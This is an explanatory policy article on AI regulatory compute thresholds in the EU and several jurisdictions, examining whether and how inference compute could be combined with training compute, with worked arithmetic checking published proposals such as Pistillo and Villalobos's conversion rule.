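# Combining training and inference compute in one regulatory threshold for AI models

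## What do compute thresholds count, and what do they leave out?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law places duties on an AI model's developer or presumes that the model is risky. The European Union, California and South Korea each have one in force. All three count the computation used to make a model, but not the computation used to run it afterwards. This omission made little difference when most models used a similar, modest amount of computation for each answer. Developers have since learned to get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, so training compute has become a less complete guide to what a model can do.

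### Counting in FLOP

Compute thresholds count floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP per second to its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Each step in the exponent is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25, and 10^27 is a thousand times 10^24.

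A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement to predict what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage and traditionally by far the largest, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Inference is the use of the model to respond to requests. The model generates each answer one token at a time, and its parameters stay fixed.

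Two rules of thumb give the cost of these activities to a fair approximation:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The 2 in the second rule arises because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition for every token in a forward pass through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, or 4 operations per parameter per token, so training takes about 6 in total.

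Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters (10^11) and is trained on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13). At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand A100s running at their rated speed would need a little over six weeks, and longer in practice because chips do not sustain that speed. After training, the model uses 2 FLOP per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP, for each token. Both rules leave out part of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the calculation should count only those active parameters.

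Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, but the European and Californian laws also count later stages of training. Heim and Koessler's reasons included that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to pretraining compute and, excluding one small robotics model, never more than about 14% in the cases they knew of. Those figures are now outdated. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pretraining.

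Training compute includes some inference. In reinforcement learning, a model must generate attempts before they can be graded, and developers also use existing models to write synthetic text for training new ones. European law expressly counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. The thresholds leave out the inference that a finished model performs for its users.

### The thresholds in December 2026

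The numbers now in force are these:

- European Union: more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act, whose official text is in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model above this number counts, by presumption, as one with "high impact capabilities" and so with systemic risk.
- California: more than 10^26 operations. The definition is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, and the law took effect in January 2026, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.
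- South Korea: 10^26 FLOP, together with two further criteria, the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* gives 22 January 2026 as the starting date and notes that the ministry in charge is generally deferring fines for at least a year.

Laws in two more American states take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026 (Davis Polk). The act uses California's definition of the models it covers (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois followed in July with a law that takes effect on the same date (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its thresholds are close to those of the other two states (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois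 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold anywhere, requiring reports on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. In June 2026, a federal bill modeled on the state laws was still a discussion draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

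The model in the worked example, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would exceed the European threshold but fall far below all the others. The European Commission says it set its lower threshold to capture the most advanced models of the time, but the frontier has since advanced. Bertuzzi (2026), reporting for the news service MLex, wrote in April that the threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

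Heim and Koessler's case for training compute begins with scaling laws. As training compute grows, a model's prediction errors fall predictably and its capabilities tend to rise. A developer can also easily calculate training compute from the model's specifications or records of chip use, and can estimate it before training begins.

Training compute goes with lower error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge that each link is loose. They therefore want the threshold to act as a first filter that picks out models for closer study, and they leave the choice of safeguards mostly to that study. The filter can include some harmless models, because later tests will clear them. But a dangerous model that it misses may never be tested, so a second route to high capability that adds nothing to the training total is a problem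 for this filter.

### Three amounts under one name

People use "inference compute" for at least three quantities: the compute a model uses for one token, for one task, and for all its users over some period. The figures below are for the model with 100 billion parameters and assume a number of requests chosen to resemble a popular service.

| Quantity | Assumption | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 2 × 10^11 parameters' worth of work | 2 × 10^11 |
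| One task, short answer | 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10^14 |
| One task, long chain of reasoning | 100,000 tokens | 2 × 10^16 |
| One task, 1,000 long chains, best answer kept | 100 million tokens | 2 × 10^19 |
| All users, one day | 1 billion short answers | 2 × 10^23 |
| All users, one year | 365 billion short answers | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Training, for comparison | 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The first row and the yearly total differ by more than fourteen orders of magnitude. A short answer takes one 60-billionth of the compute used in the training run, but at a billion answers a day, the service uses more compute than training did after two months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also states, without the arithmetic, that a single request needs far less compute than training, but that the requests to a widely used system can together exceed training compute by several orders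 of magnitude.

Inference compute per token depends on the size of the model, and users cannot increase it. Developers can reduce it by pruning parameters that contribute little or storing them at lower precision, often with little or no loss of performance. A lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean a less capable model.

Using more inference compute per task, by contrast, can improve the same model's answers. One way is to let the model write out intermediate steps before answering. Another is repeated sampling, in which the model answers the same question many times and some procedure selects the best attempt. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, which means it was trained further to write long chains of such steps. The announcement included two charts, which Ord reproduces, showing that accuracy on a difficult mathematics test rose with the compute used for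 reinforcement learning and with the compute used on each problem. The benefit of more inference compute varies considerably by task. Ord expects it to be greatest where a solution can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming, or where a person would need a long time to think.

A model's total inference compute over all users mostly measures its popularity. If a hundred million people ask a model for recipes, its cumulative deployment compute rises, but its knowledge of chemistry doesn't change. A regulator may still care about the total because more inference compute lets someone run many copies at once. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* names cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns as uses that would benefit from this. Running more copies extends the reach of an ability the model already has. Of the three quantities, only the compute per task changes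 what a given model can do on a given problem, provided that "task" includes every draft, step and discarded attempt.

### Ord's example

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform as well as a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The smaller model's training compute is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one, while the larger model's is ten times the Californian threshold. If the two perform alike, a rule based only on training compute would still cover only the larger model.

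The extra inference for a single task would take little compute compared with training. By the rules for estimating compute, training a model with 33 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes almost exactly 10^24 FLOP. A thousand-token answer from that model takes about 6.6 × 10^13 FLOP. Multiplying that by 10,000 gives 6.6 × 10^17 FLOP, which is less than a millionth of the training compute and would take an A100 about 35 minutes at its rated speed. Answering every request this way would multiply a service's computing bill by 10,000, so Ord expects the threat to appear first on a small number of important tasks, where somebody might be willing to pay for 100,000 times the usual inference compute.

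Models above the threshold can use extra inference too, and Ord still expects the most capable systems to rely on large amounts of compute. The problem he describes is that models below the threshold, which the law treats as ordinary, could become more capable than ordinary models if a customer has enough chips to run extra inference.

The numbers in the example are illustrative. Ord reports no experiment in which a model of 10^24 FLOP caught up with one of 10^27, and the same figures appeared in an earlier version of his essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). They are consistent with the research he cites, which suggests that ten times more inference on a task does about as much as three to ten times more pretraining. But if inference increased 10,000-fold, that range would make the smaller model equivalent to one trained with anywhere from about 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. The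 low end only just reaches California's threshold, and the high end is a hundred times above it.

It is doubtful that the range can be stretched that far. Ord notes that the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and more inference then doesn't help until someone improves the method. He takes OpenAI's o3 as a sign that developers are finding ways to keep the gains going for longer. In a December 2024 demonstration, o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, and scored far higher on a test of abstract puzzles. The comparison makes it plausible that a model can make good use of that much inference. But o3 and o1-mini were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the inference and how much from the better underlying model.

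## Who has proposed combining training and deployment compute, and how would their rules work?

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) appears to contain the only published proposal that converts inference compute into training compute at a stated rate and then compares the result with a legal threshold. Other writers propose adding up all compute, scoring models on many factors, or setting separate limits for training and inference. Pistillo and Villalobos give enough numbers to check their rule, but their worked example contains a small arithmetic error and a larger error about how much compute an ordinary answer takes.

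### Converting inference into training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos looked for techniques that let a developer build a more capable model without crossing a training compute threshold. They discuss heavy fine-tuning, training a new model with the help of an existing one, enlarging a trained model, and using more inference. They usually propose estimating how much training compute a technique saves and adjusting the legal count by that amount. For example, reusing an existing model can reduce the compute needed up to tenfold, so they would lower the European threshold for models built this way from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP.

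For inference, Pistillo and Villalobos would treat a model as crossing the threshold when its extra inference compute is equivalent to enough additional training compute to have put it over. "Extra" means above the compute-optimal level. A developer trains a model compute-optimally by dividing a fixed training budget between model size and training data to get the best performance. In such models, the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so training compute grows with the square of the model's size. Inference compute grows in proportion to size, and therefore with the square root of training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they put the compute-optimal level of inference at about 10^11 FLOP per request.

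They give two conversions:

- For most tasks, 2 to 3 orders of magnitude (OOM) of extra inference replace about 2 OOM of training compute. Beyond that, performance usually reaches a plateau.
- For mathematics and coding, 5 to 6 OOM of extra inference replace 3 to 4 OOM of training compute.

The exchange rate, meaning the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute needed to replace one OOM of training compute at equal performance, is therefore 1 to 1.5 for most tasks. For mathematics and coding it is between 1.25 and 2, depending on which ends of the two ranges are paired. The figures come from estimates that Villalobos and David Atkinson published in 2023 at Epoch AI, a research group. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates of compute savings were not designed to measure those savings.

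In symbols, let T be training compute, I the inference compute for one request, and I₀ the compute-optimal inference compute. The rule then has three steps:

1. Calculate the excess: E = log₁₀(I ÷ I₀).
2. Use the conversions to find S, the OOM of training compute that this excess replaces.
3. Compare T × 10^S with the threshold.

The third step gives the model's training-equivalent compute, the amount of training it would have needed to perform as well with ordinary inference. An early draft of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed, used a similar idea. It covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Heim and Koessler also discussed "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, but considered it hard to measure. Pistillo and Villalobos apply the same kind of adjustment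 to inference.

### Checking the example

Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate the rule with a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, whose compute-optimal inference is around 10^11 FLOP. The developer instead uses 10^15 FLOP for inference. They describe the excess as three orders of magnitude, worth about two orders of magnitude of training compute. Raising the original 10^24 by two orders of magnitude gives 10^26 FLOP, which is above the European threshold of 10^25.

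Going from 10^11 to 10^15, however, is an increase of four orders of magnitude (OOM), not three. A few paragraphs earlier, the same authors correctly describe going from 10^11 to 10^14 as three, so 10^15 is probably a slip for 10^14. The model crosses the European threshold either way. If four is correct, the increase exceeds the 2 to 3 OOM at which most tasks plateau, and the saving on those tasks stays at about 2 OOM. For mathematics and coding, scaling the authors' figures down in proportion gives a saving of about 2.4 to 2.7 OOM, or a total of roughly 2.5 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

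The developer has used far less than 10^26 FLOP, as the request takes only 10^15 FLOP, a billionth of the training compute. The rule counts the training compute that the inference replaces rather than the operations the chips performed.

According to a footnote, the example is purely illustrative and the equivalence could change with the task. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, cites the paper and repeats the numbers without this caveat, stating that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training may need only 10^24 with enough inference. Neither work reports measurements comparing two such models.

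### An ordinary answer already counts as excess

The baseline of 10^11 FLOP is a bigger problem than the miscounted exponent. Pistillo and Villalobos say the baseline is inference compute per request, but 10^11 FLOP is close to what such a model uses for a single token. They start from the compute per token and then apply the result to a whole request.

They do not make the following calculation, which uses the two rules of thumb for training and inference compute and assumes that a compute-optimal model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, training compute is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N² FLOP. Setting this equal to 10^24 FLOP gives a model with about 91 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, one token takes about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP, and a thousand-token answer, a page or two of text, takes about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP.

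The table shows how far different requests to this model exceed the published baseline, and how far they would exceed a baseline of a single 1,000-token answer.

| Request | FLOP | OOM above 10^11 | OOM above a 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1.8 × 10^11 | 0.3 | None |
| 100-token answer | 1.8 × 10^13 | 2.3 | None |
| 1,000-token answer | 1.8 × 10^14 | 3.3 | 0 |
| The published example, about 5,500 tokens | 10^15 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
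| 100,000-token chain of reasoning | 1.8 × 10^16 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 drafts of 1,000 tokens each | 1.8 × 10^17 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

A short paragraph of 100 tokens falls in the range that the rule converts into 2 orders of magnitude of training compute. An ordinary page or two of text has an excess of about 3 orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the rule would multiply the training compute of nearly every language model by 100 as soon as someone asked it a normal question. Any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would then cross the European threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2024. A lawmaker could get almost the same result by lowering the threshold to 10^23 FLOP and ignoring inference.

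The baseline also doesn't fit the evidence for the conversions. Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate the trade-off with repeated sampling. In their mathematics example, taking ten times as many samples improves performance about as much as using five times the training compute. Such an experiment starts from one complete answer, so the rate it measures doesn't cover the first thousand tokens, which the model needs to answer at all.

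### What a repaired baseline would need

The simplest fix is to replace the compute for one token with the compute for one ordinary answer. This would be the reference inference budget, the per-task compute above which a regulator starts counting extra inference. For the 91-billion-parameter model, a budget of 1,000 tokens is 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP. The request in the published example exceeds that by only 0.7 OOM. If an exchange rate of 1 to 1.5 holds for such a small excess, the training-equivalent compute is between about 3 × 10^24 and 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model stays below the European threshold. To be credited with the full 2 OOM, the model would have to generate between 100,000 and a million tokens for one task.

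The budget of 1,000 tokens is only a placeholder. A yes-or-no question needs a handful of tokens and a computer program may need many thousands, so a regulator would have to set a different budget for each kind of task or accept a rough average. Reasoning models make the choice harder because they normally write long chains of intermediate steps. A reasoning model that always wrote 100,000 tokens would exceed a fixed budget of 1,000 tokens by two orders of magnitude on every request, but it would have no excess if its budget were based on its own usual behaviour.

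The budget should also depend on the compute the model actually uses per token, rather than on a figure inferred from its training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that compute-optimality is a somewhat artificial standard and that most developers depart from it. The 33-billion-parameter model described earlier also took about 10^24 FLOP to train but needs only 6.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. Under a baseline calculated from training compute alone, it could generate almost three times as many tokens as the compute-optimal model before exceeding the baseline by the same amount.

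Finally, a law would have to specify which request counts. Customers make millions of requests to a popular model, and the published rule refers only to the inference compute that "an AI developer uses". If the threshold applies to the request that uses the most compute, one customer who pays for 1,000 drafts can push a model over it. If it applies to the average request, a few requests that use far more compute will barely affect the result, and Ord expects the danger to appear first in those requests.

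### Cost and enforcement

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge two uncertainties. The first is whether developers would use the loophole at all. Training is a one-time expense, but a developer that relies on extra inference pays for it with every request, which makes the service harder to offer to many users. They therefore think the technique may be less concerning than expected.

The expense may well deter a company from running a mass-market service this way, but it matters less for the few important tasks that Ord has in mind. Developers also routinely sell moderate increases in inference because these improve answers, whether or not they also help the developers stay below a threshold. Ansari writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all tell customers how many tokens their models use for reasoning, and that Google lets customers choose among several levels of thinking.

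Pistillo and Villalobos also worry about enforcement in mathematics and coding. If inference can replace 3 to 4 orders of magnitude of training compute in those fields, the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover models trained with only 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP. About 53 Nvidia A100 chips, running at their rated speed, could perform 10^22 FLOP in a week. They note that hundreds of models were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and even more with over 10^22, and that regulators would struggle to monitor how all of them are used.

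Even with enough inspectors, a regulator applying the rule could not know in advance which small models will receive a million times the usual inference on a hard problem. Many never will, so instead of filtering models before release, the regulator would have to monitor how people use a very large number of them to find the few that do.

### Whether developers should answer for inference

In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study written for the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) argue that the European threshold should not count downstream inference. They reason that the threshold is aimed at developers, while companies and users apply these inference techniques after the developer has finished the model. They do not rule out that combining training compute with downstream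 inference could be useful in some contexts, but they do not say which contexts or offer a formula. The editors state that the study represents its authors' opinion and not the position of the Joint Research Centre or the Commission, so it does not indicate that the Commission plans to combine the two.

Erben and colleagues distinguish training compute from deployment compute by whether the computation helps to change the final model's parameters. They illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move during training, it searched through possible continuations, which used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Learning from the move then used only about 10^11 FLOP. They would count the search as training compute, although it is technically inference, because its results were used to update the program's parameters. They would not count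 the same search if a customer ran it with the finished program.

The argument from downstream use works well for a customer who generates thousands of drafts on rented chips, since the developer may not know about it. It is weaker for a reasoning model, because the developer trained the model to use long chains of steps, decides how long they can be, and usually runs the chips. Erben and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the study that the boundary between training and deployment is dissolving, and give OpenAI's o1 as an example.

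They also see less need for a perfect threshold than Pistillo and Villalobos do, because the AI Act lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. They therefore recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 so that the regulator can concentrate on fewer models. A combined rule would instead bring more models in.

### Weighted scores, plain totals and separate limits

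Watson's *Beyond Compute* (2025) proposes the most detailed set of weights, but most of them apply to factors other than compute. Her framework scores an AI system on thirteen dimensions, for example from 0 to 10, multiplies each score by a fixed percentage and adds the results. Emergent capabilities and autonomy carry the most weight, at 11% each. Inference compute, algorithmic efficiency and openness of the code count for 9% each; value alignment and deceptiveness for 8% each; and training compute, model architecture and size, and novel architectures or hardware for 7% each. Distributed training counts for 6%, and training data and the use of outside tools count for 4% each.

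A regulator could not apply these percentages as a threshold, because Watson sets no total at which legal duties would begin and doesn't say how many FLOP correspond to a score of 3 or 8. Without a scale for converting FLOP into scores, the percentages imply no exchange rate between training and inference. Nothing in the framework suggests that one point stands for one OOM in both categories. If one point did, about 0.8 OOM of inference would replace one OOM of training, which would give inference more weight than either of Pistillo and Villalobos's conversions. The two compute categories together can contribute at most 1.6 points out of 10, so even an enormous increase in inference would barely change the total unless it also raised the scores for capabilities or autonomy.

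*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), a mathematical study of how models search for answers, comes closer to a formula based on compute alone. It warns that policymakers who ignore inference risk underestimating a model's real-world impact, and it proposes measuring capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. In such a sum, each tenfold increase in either quantity adds a fixed number of points, and the ratio of the weights determines how much of one can replace the other. If training had a weight of 3 and inference a weight of 2, for example, 1.5 OOM of inference would replace one OOM of training. Pistillo and Villalobos's rule has the same basic structure, but this paper proposes a measure of capability, not a legal threshold.

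Others would count both kinds of compute without converting between them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggests counting all compute used in development and deployment, with cloud providers tracking spending on inference above a set level. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines the "output compute" of an answer as all the computation that went into it, including the training of every model involved. If a model was trained with 10^24 FLOP, using 10^18 FLOP on an answer raises this total by one part in a million. Extra inference for a single task therefore barely changes the total, however much it improves the answer.

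*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify compute thresholds, and none of those four combines training and inference compute in one number. Aguirre's proposal, for example, would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP and, separately, processing speeds above 10^20 FLOP per second, with licensing or monitoring starting at 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP per second, respectively. The lower speed threshold, which equals the rated speed of about 3,200 A100s, could restrict a large service but would not cover Ord's example, which needs only one A100.

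Far more publications criticize the gap than propose a formula for closing it. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi argues, as Ord does, that models trained below a threshold can match the most capable ones when given more inference. In a September 2026 survey that covers both Watson's framework and Pistillo and Villalobos's rule, Ansari concludes that none of the works reviewed specifies the technical mechanisms for governing inference in practice. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord considered counting deployment inference toward the threshold but expected "serious problems". He suggested instead a lower training threshold for models whose developers have prepared them to benefit from heavy inference.

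## Should the two kinds of compute be added or multiplied?

Proposals for combining the two kinds of compute either add them or multiply them. Caputo and *Keep the Future Human* add the compute for running a model to the compute for training it. Pistillo and Villalobos instead scale training compute up by a factor that depends on the inference for one request. With T for training compute, the general forms are:

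- Weighted sum: S = T + wD, where D is cumulative deployment compute and w is a fixed weight.
- Product: E = T × (I ÷ I₀)^(1/r), where I is per-task inference compute, I₀ is the reference inference budget, r is the exchange rate and E is training-equivalent compute. A cap on I allows for the plateau.

The product is better than the sum for estimating what a model can do, and no choice of w makes the sum behave like the product. The sum mostly measures how much a model is used, because D grows with the number of users.

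### Deriving the product

Imagine a chart with training compute up the side, per-task inference compute along the bottom, and every step on either axis a factor of ten. An equal-capability curve joins all the combinations that earn the same score. If the exchange rate is constant, the curve is a straight line sloping down to the right. A model with one OOM less training compute needs r OOM more inference, wherever on the line it starts. The equation of the line is:

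log T + (1/r) × log I = constant

To find a model's training-equivalent compute, slide along its line to the reference budget I₀ and read off the training compute there, E. Both points satisfy the same equation, so:

log E + (1/r) × log I₀ = log T + (1/r) × log I

Moving the I₀ term to the right gives log E = log T + (1/r) × log(I ÷ I₀). Removing the logarithms gives the product.

Suppose r is 1.4 and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 25 times the reference budget. The extra 1.4 OOM of inference replaces one OOM of training, so E is 10^25 FLOP. In Ord's example, where the same model uses 10,000 times the usual inference, the formula gives about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than his 10^27.

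The exchange rate of 1.4 OOM of inference per OOM of pretraining is a working figure. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives the product as a rule of thumb in logarithms, adding 0.7 times the OOM of inference to the OOM of pretraining. One OOM of pretraining is therefore worth 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, OOM of inference. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, also reports 1.4, based on scores on a test of difficult science questions. However, his token counts for models an OOM apart in training, 111,300 and 1.6 million, differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 OOM.

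Ord warns against relying too heavily on his rule, partly because users can adjust the amount of inference to suit each task.

The line also has to end somewhere. Ruiloba Portilla's charts show roughly L-shaped curves, in which extra inference makes up for missing training only within a certain range. The formula can allow for this by replacing I with the smaller of I and the plateau, I_max:

E = T × (min(I, I_max) ÷ I₀)^(1/r)

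The level at which performance plateaus depends partly on how a system chooses among its answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* illustrates this with two tasks that each have one right and one wrong answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one task and 20% of the time on the other. If it tries each task many times and a perfect checker picks out any correct attempt, it will eventually solve both. If it takes a majority vote instead, it will get the easier task right and the harder one wrong, so its score will level off at 50%. Even a perfect checker can't help with a task that requires skills the model never learned.

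A legal cap based on majority voting would be too low once developers had a good checker. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown over time, but scores still level off in every period he examines.

### The same conversion under other names

Before reasoning models existed, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the same idea to compare ways of improving a finished model. They defined the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

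1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C, with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute a model without the improvement would need to match that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Both C and C′ assume compute-optimal training. A gain of 5 means the improvement raises performance on that test as much as using five times the training compute would. When the improvement is extra inference, C′ is the training-equivalent compute E, and the gain is the factor (I ÷ I₀)^(1/r).

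Davidson and colleagues also estimated what each technique added to the cost of inference:

| Technique | Inference cost | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (prompting a model to reason step by step) | 10 times | More than 9 on many tests |
| Verification (a second model rates 100 candidate solutions) | 200 times | More than 26 on a mathematics test |
| LATS (an agent that searches through possible actions) | About 80 times | More than 10 on a programming test |
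| Toolformer (a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | Unchanged | More than 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates |

If the product formula holds, chain of thought, verification and LATS imply exchange rates of at most about 1, 1.6 and 1.9 respectively. These are upper limits because the gains are lower limits. Toolformer is a problem for any formula based on inference compute, because its inference compute doesn't change. The product would leave its training-equivalent compute unchanged, and fine-tuning it to use tools added only about 0.1% to its training compute.

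Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other researchers' papers instead of running experiments, so they have little confidence in any single estimate. They caution that a gain of 5 on one test does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute. Toolformer, for instance, showed no significant improvement in translation although it had a translation tool. And if the original model cannot do a task at all, such as running a chemistry experiment with laboratory equipment, the calculation has no meaningful baseline.

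Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a mathematical model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses the product in almost exactly the form above. It multiplies the compute of the largest training run by an "inference multiplier" raised to the power 1/m, where m is the exchange rate. In its worked example, a training run of 10^30 FLOP with 100 times the inference and m = 2 has an effective size of 10^31 FLOP. Users can set m from 1 to 4 (default 2) and the maximum multiplier from 10^3 to 10^7 (default 10^5).

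At the default settings, inference can multiply a training run's effective compute by about 316. At the extremes of the two ranges, the factor is as low as about 6 or as high as about 10 million, so the formula gives little guidance until someone has measured the exchange rate and the plateau. A regulator also could not simply copy the maximum multiplier, because *GATE* measures it from a small model trained on as much data as is useful. Such a model takes unusually little compute to run, and this choice of starting point accounts for one of the five orders of magnitude in the default maximum.

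*GATE* always applies the maximum multiplier, on the reasoning that users can save heavy inference for the tasks that need it. This approach would partly answer one of Ord's objections to a combined threshold, which is that existing thresholds aim to regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how people used the object. If the regulator counted all the inference a model could benefit from, the result would depend on the model and not on how people used it. But applying the same multiplier to every model would only lower the training threshold by a fixed factor.

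The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ord's rule, *GATE* and the conversions in Pistillo and Villalobos all draw on the estimates that Villalobos and Atkinson published in 2023.

### Why a fixed weight fails

Addition is most plausible when the sum counts the inference compute for a single task, I, instead of the total for all users. The weight on I must then equal the number of training FLOP that one FLOP of inference is worth.

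For small changes, the product implies that raising T by 1% raises E by 1%, while raising I by 1% raises E by only about 1/r%. Matching 1% more training therefore takes r% more inference. Since these are percentages of T and I, one extra FLOP of inference raises E as much as T ÷ (rI) extra FLOP of training.

For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that uses 10^15 FLOP on a task, with r = 1.4, the matching weight is about 7 × 10^9, so each FLOP spent on the task counts for as much as seven billion FLOP of training. A model on the same equal-capability curve with one OOM less training needs 1.4 OOM more inference, so T is 10^24 and I is about 2.5 × 10^16. Its matching weight is about 2.8 × 10^7, roughly 250 times smaller.

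All four models in this table are equally capable according to the product. The last column shows what their scores would be under a law that fixed the weight at the value suited to the model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

| Training compute | Inference per task | Matching weight | Sum with the weight fixed at 7.1 × 10^9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^13 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 10^25 | 10^15 | 7.1 × 10^9 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
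| 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^16 | 2.8 × 10^7 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^5 | 4.5 × 10^27 |

The weighted sum gives the smallest model a score about 260 times higher than that of the model trained with 10^25 FLOP, although the two perform alike. The sum is lowest at the row used to set the weight and too high at every other row. Choosing a different weight only changes where the sum fits.

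A more accurate exchange rate wouldn't fix this. Each OOM down the curve divides the matching weight by 10^(1 + r), which is still about 160 when r is 1.2. An exchange rate measured in OOM relates ratios of compute, but a sum adds absolute amounts. Adding the logarithms avoids this problem because it is the same as multiplying the original quantities. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a measure that does this.

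### What a sum over all users measures

Proposals to add the two kinds of compute usually count deployment compute for all users, which equals the number of tasks multiplied by the average compute per task. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, relates inference compute to the number of running copies of a model and their speed.

By the usual rule of thumb, training a small model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eightieth of the European threshold of 10^25. If the model then gave 1.4 billion 1,000-token answers a day, it would use just over 10^25 FLOP in a year. Adding the two with a weight of 1 would put the model over the threshold, even if people only used it to rewrite emails.

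Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a single customer gives it 1,000 very hard problems and pays for 1,000 long chains of reasoning on each, at 2 × 10^19 FLOP per problem. This adds only 2 × 10^22 FLOP, so the sum is 9.02 × 10^24 FLOP and the model stays below the threshold. If the two kinds of compute were multiplied instead, the model's training-equivalent compute would be about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, even if the plateau limited the useful extra inference to 100 times an ordinary answer.

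Caputo acknowledges that his own proposal to track inference through cloud providers has a similar weakness, because dangerous capabilities may not require unusually large amounts of compute. He also considers the scheme more intrusive than tracking large training runs, because regulators would have to learn what customers were doing.

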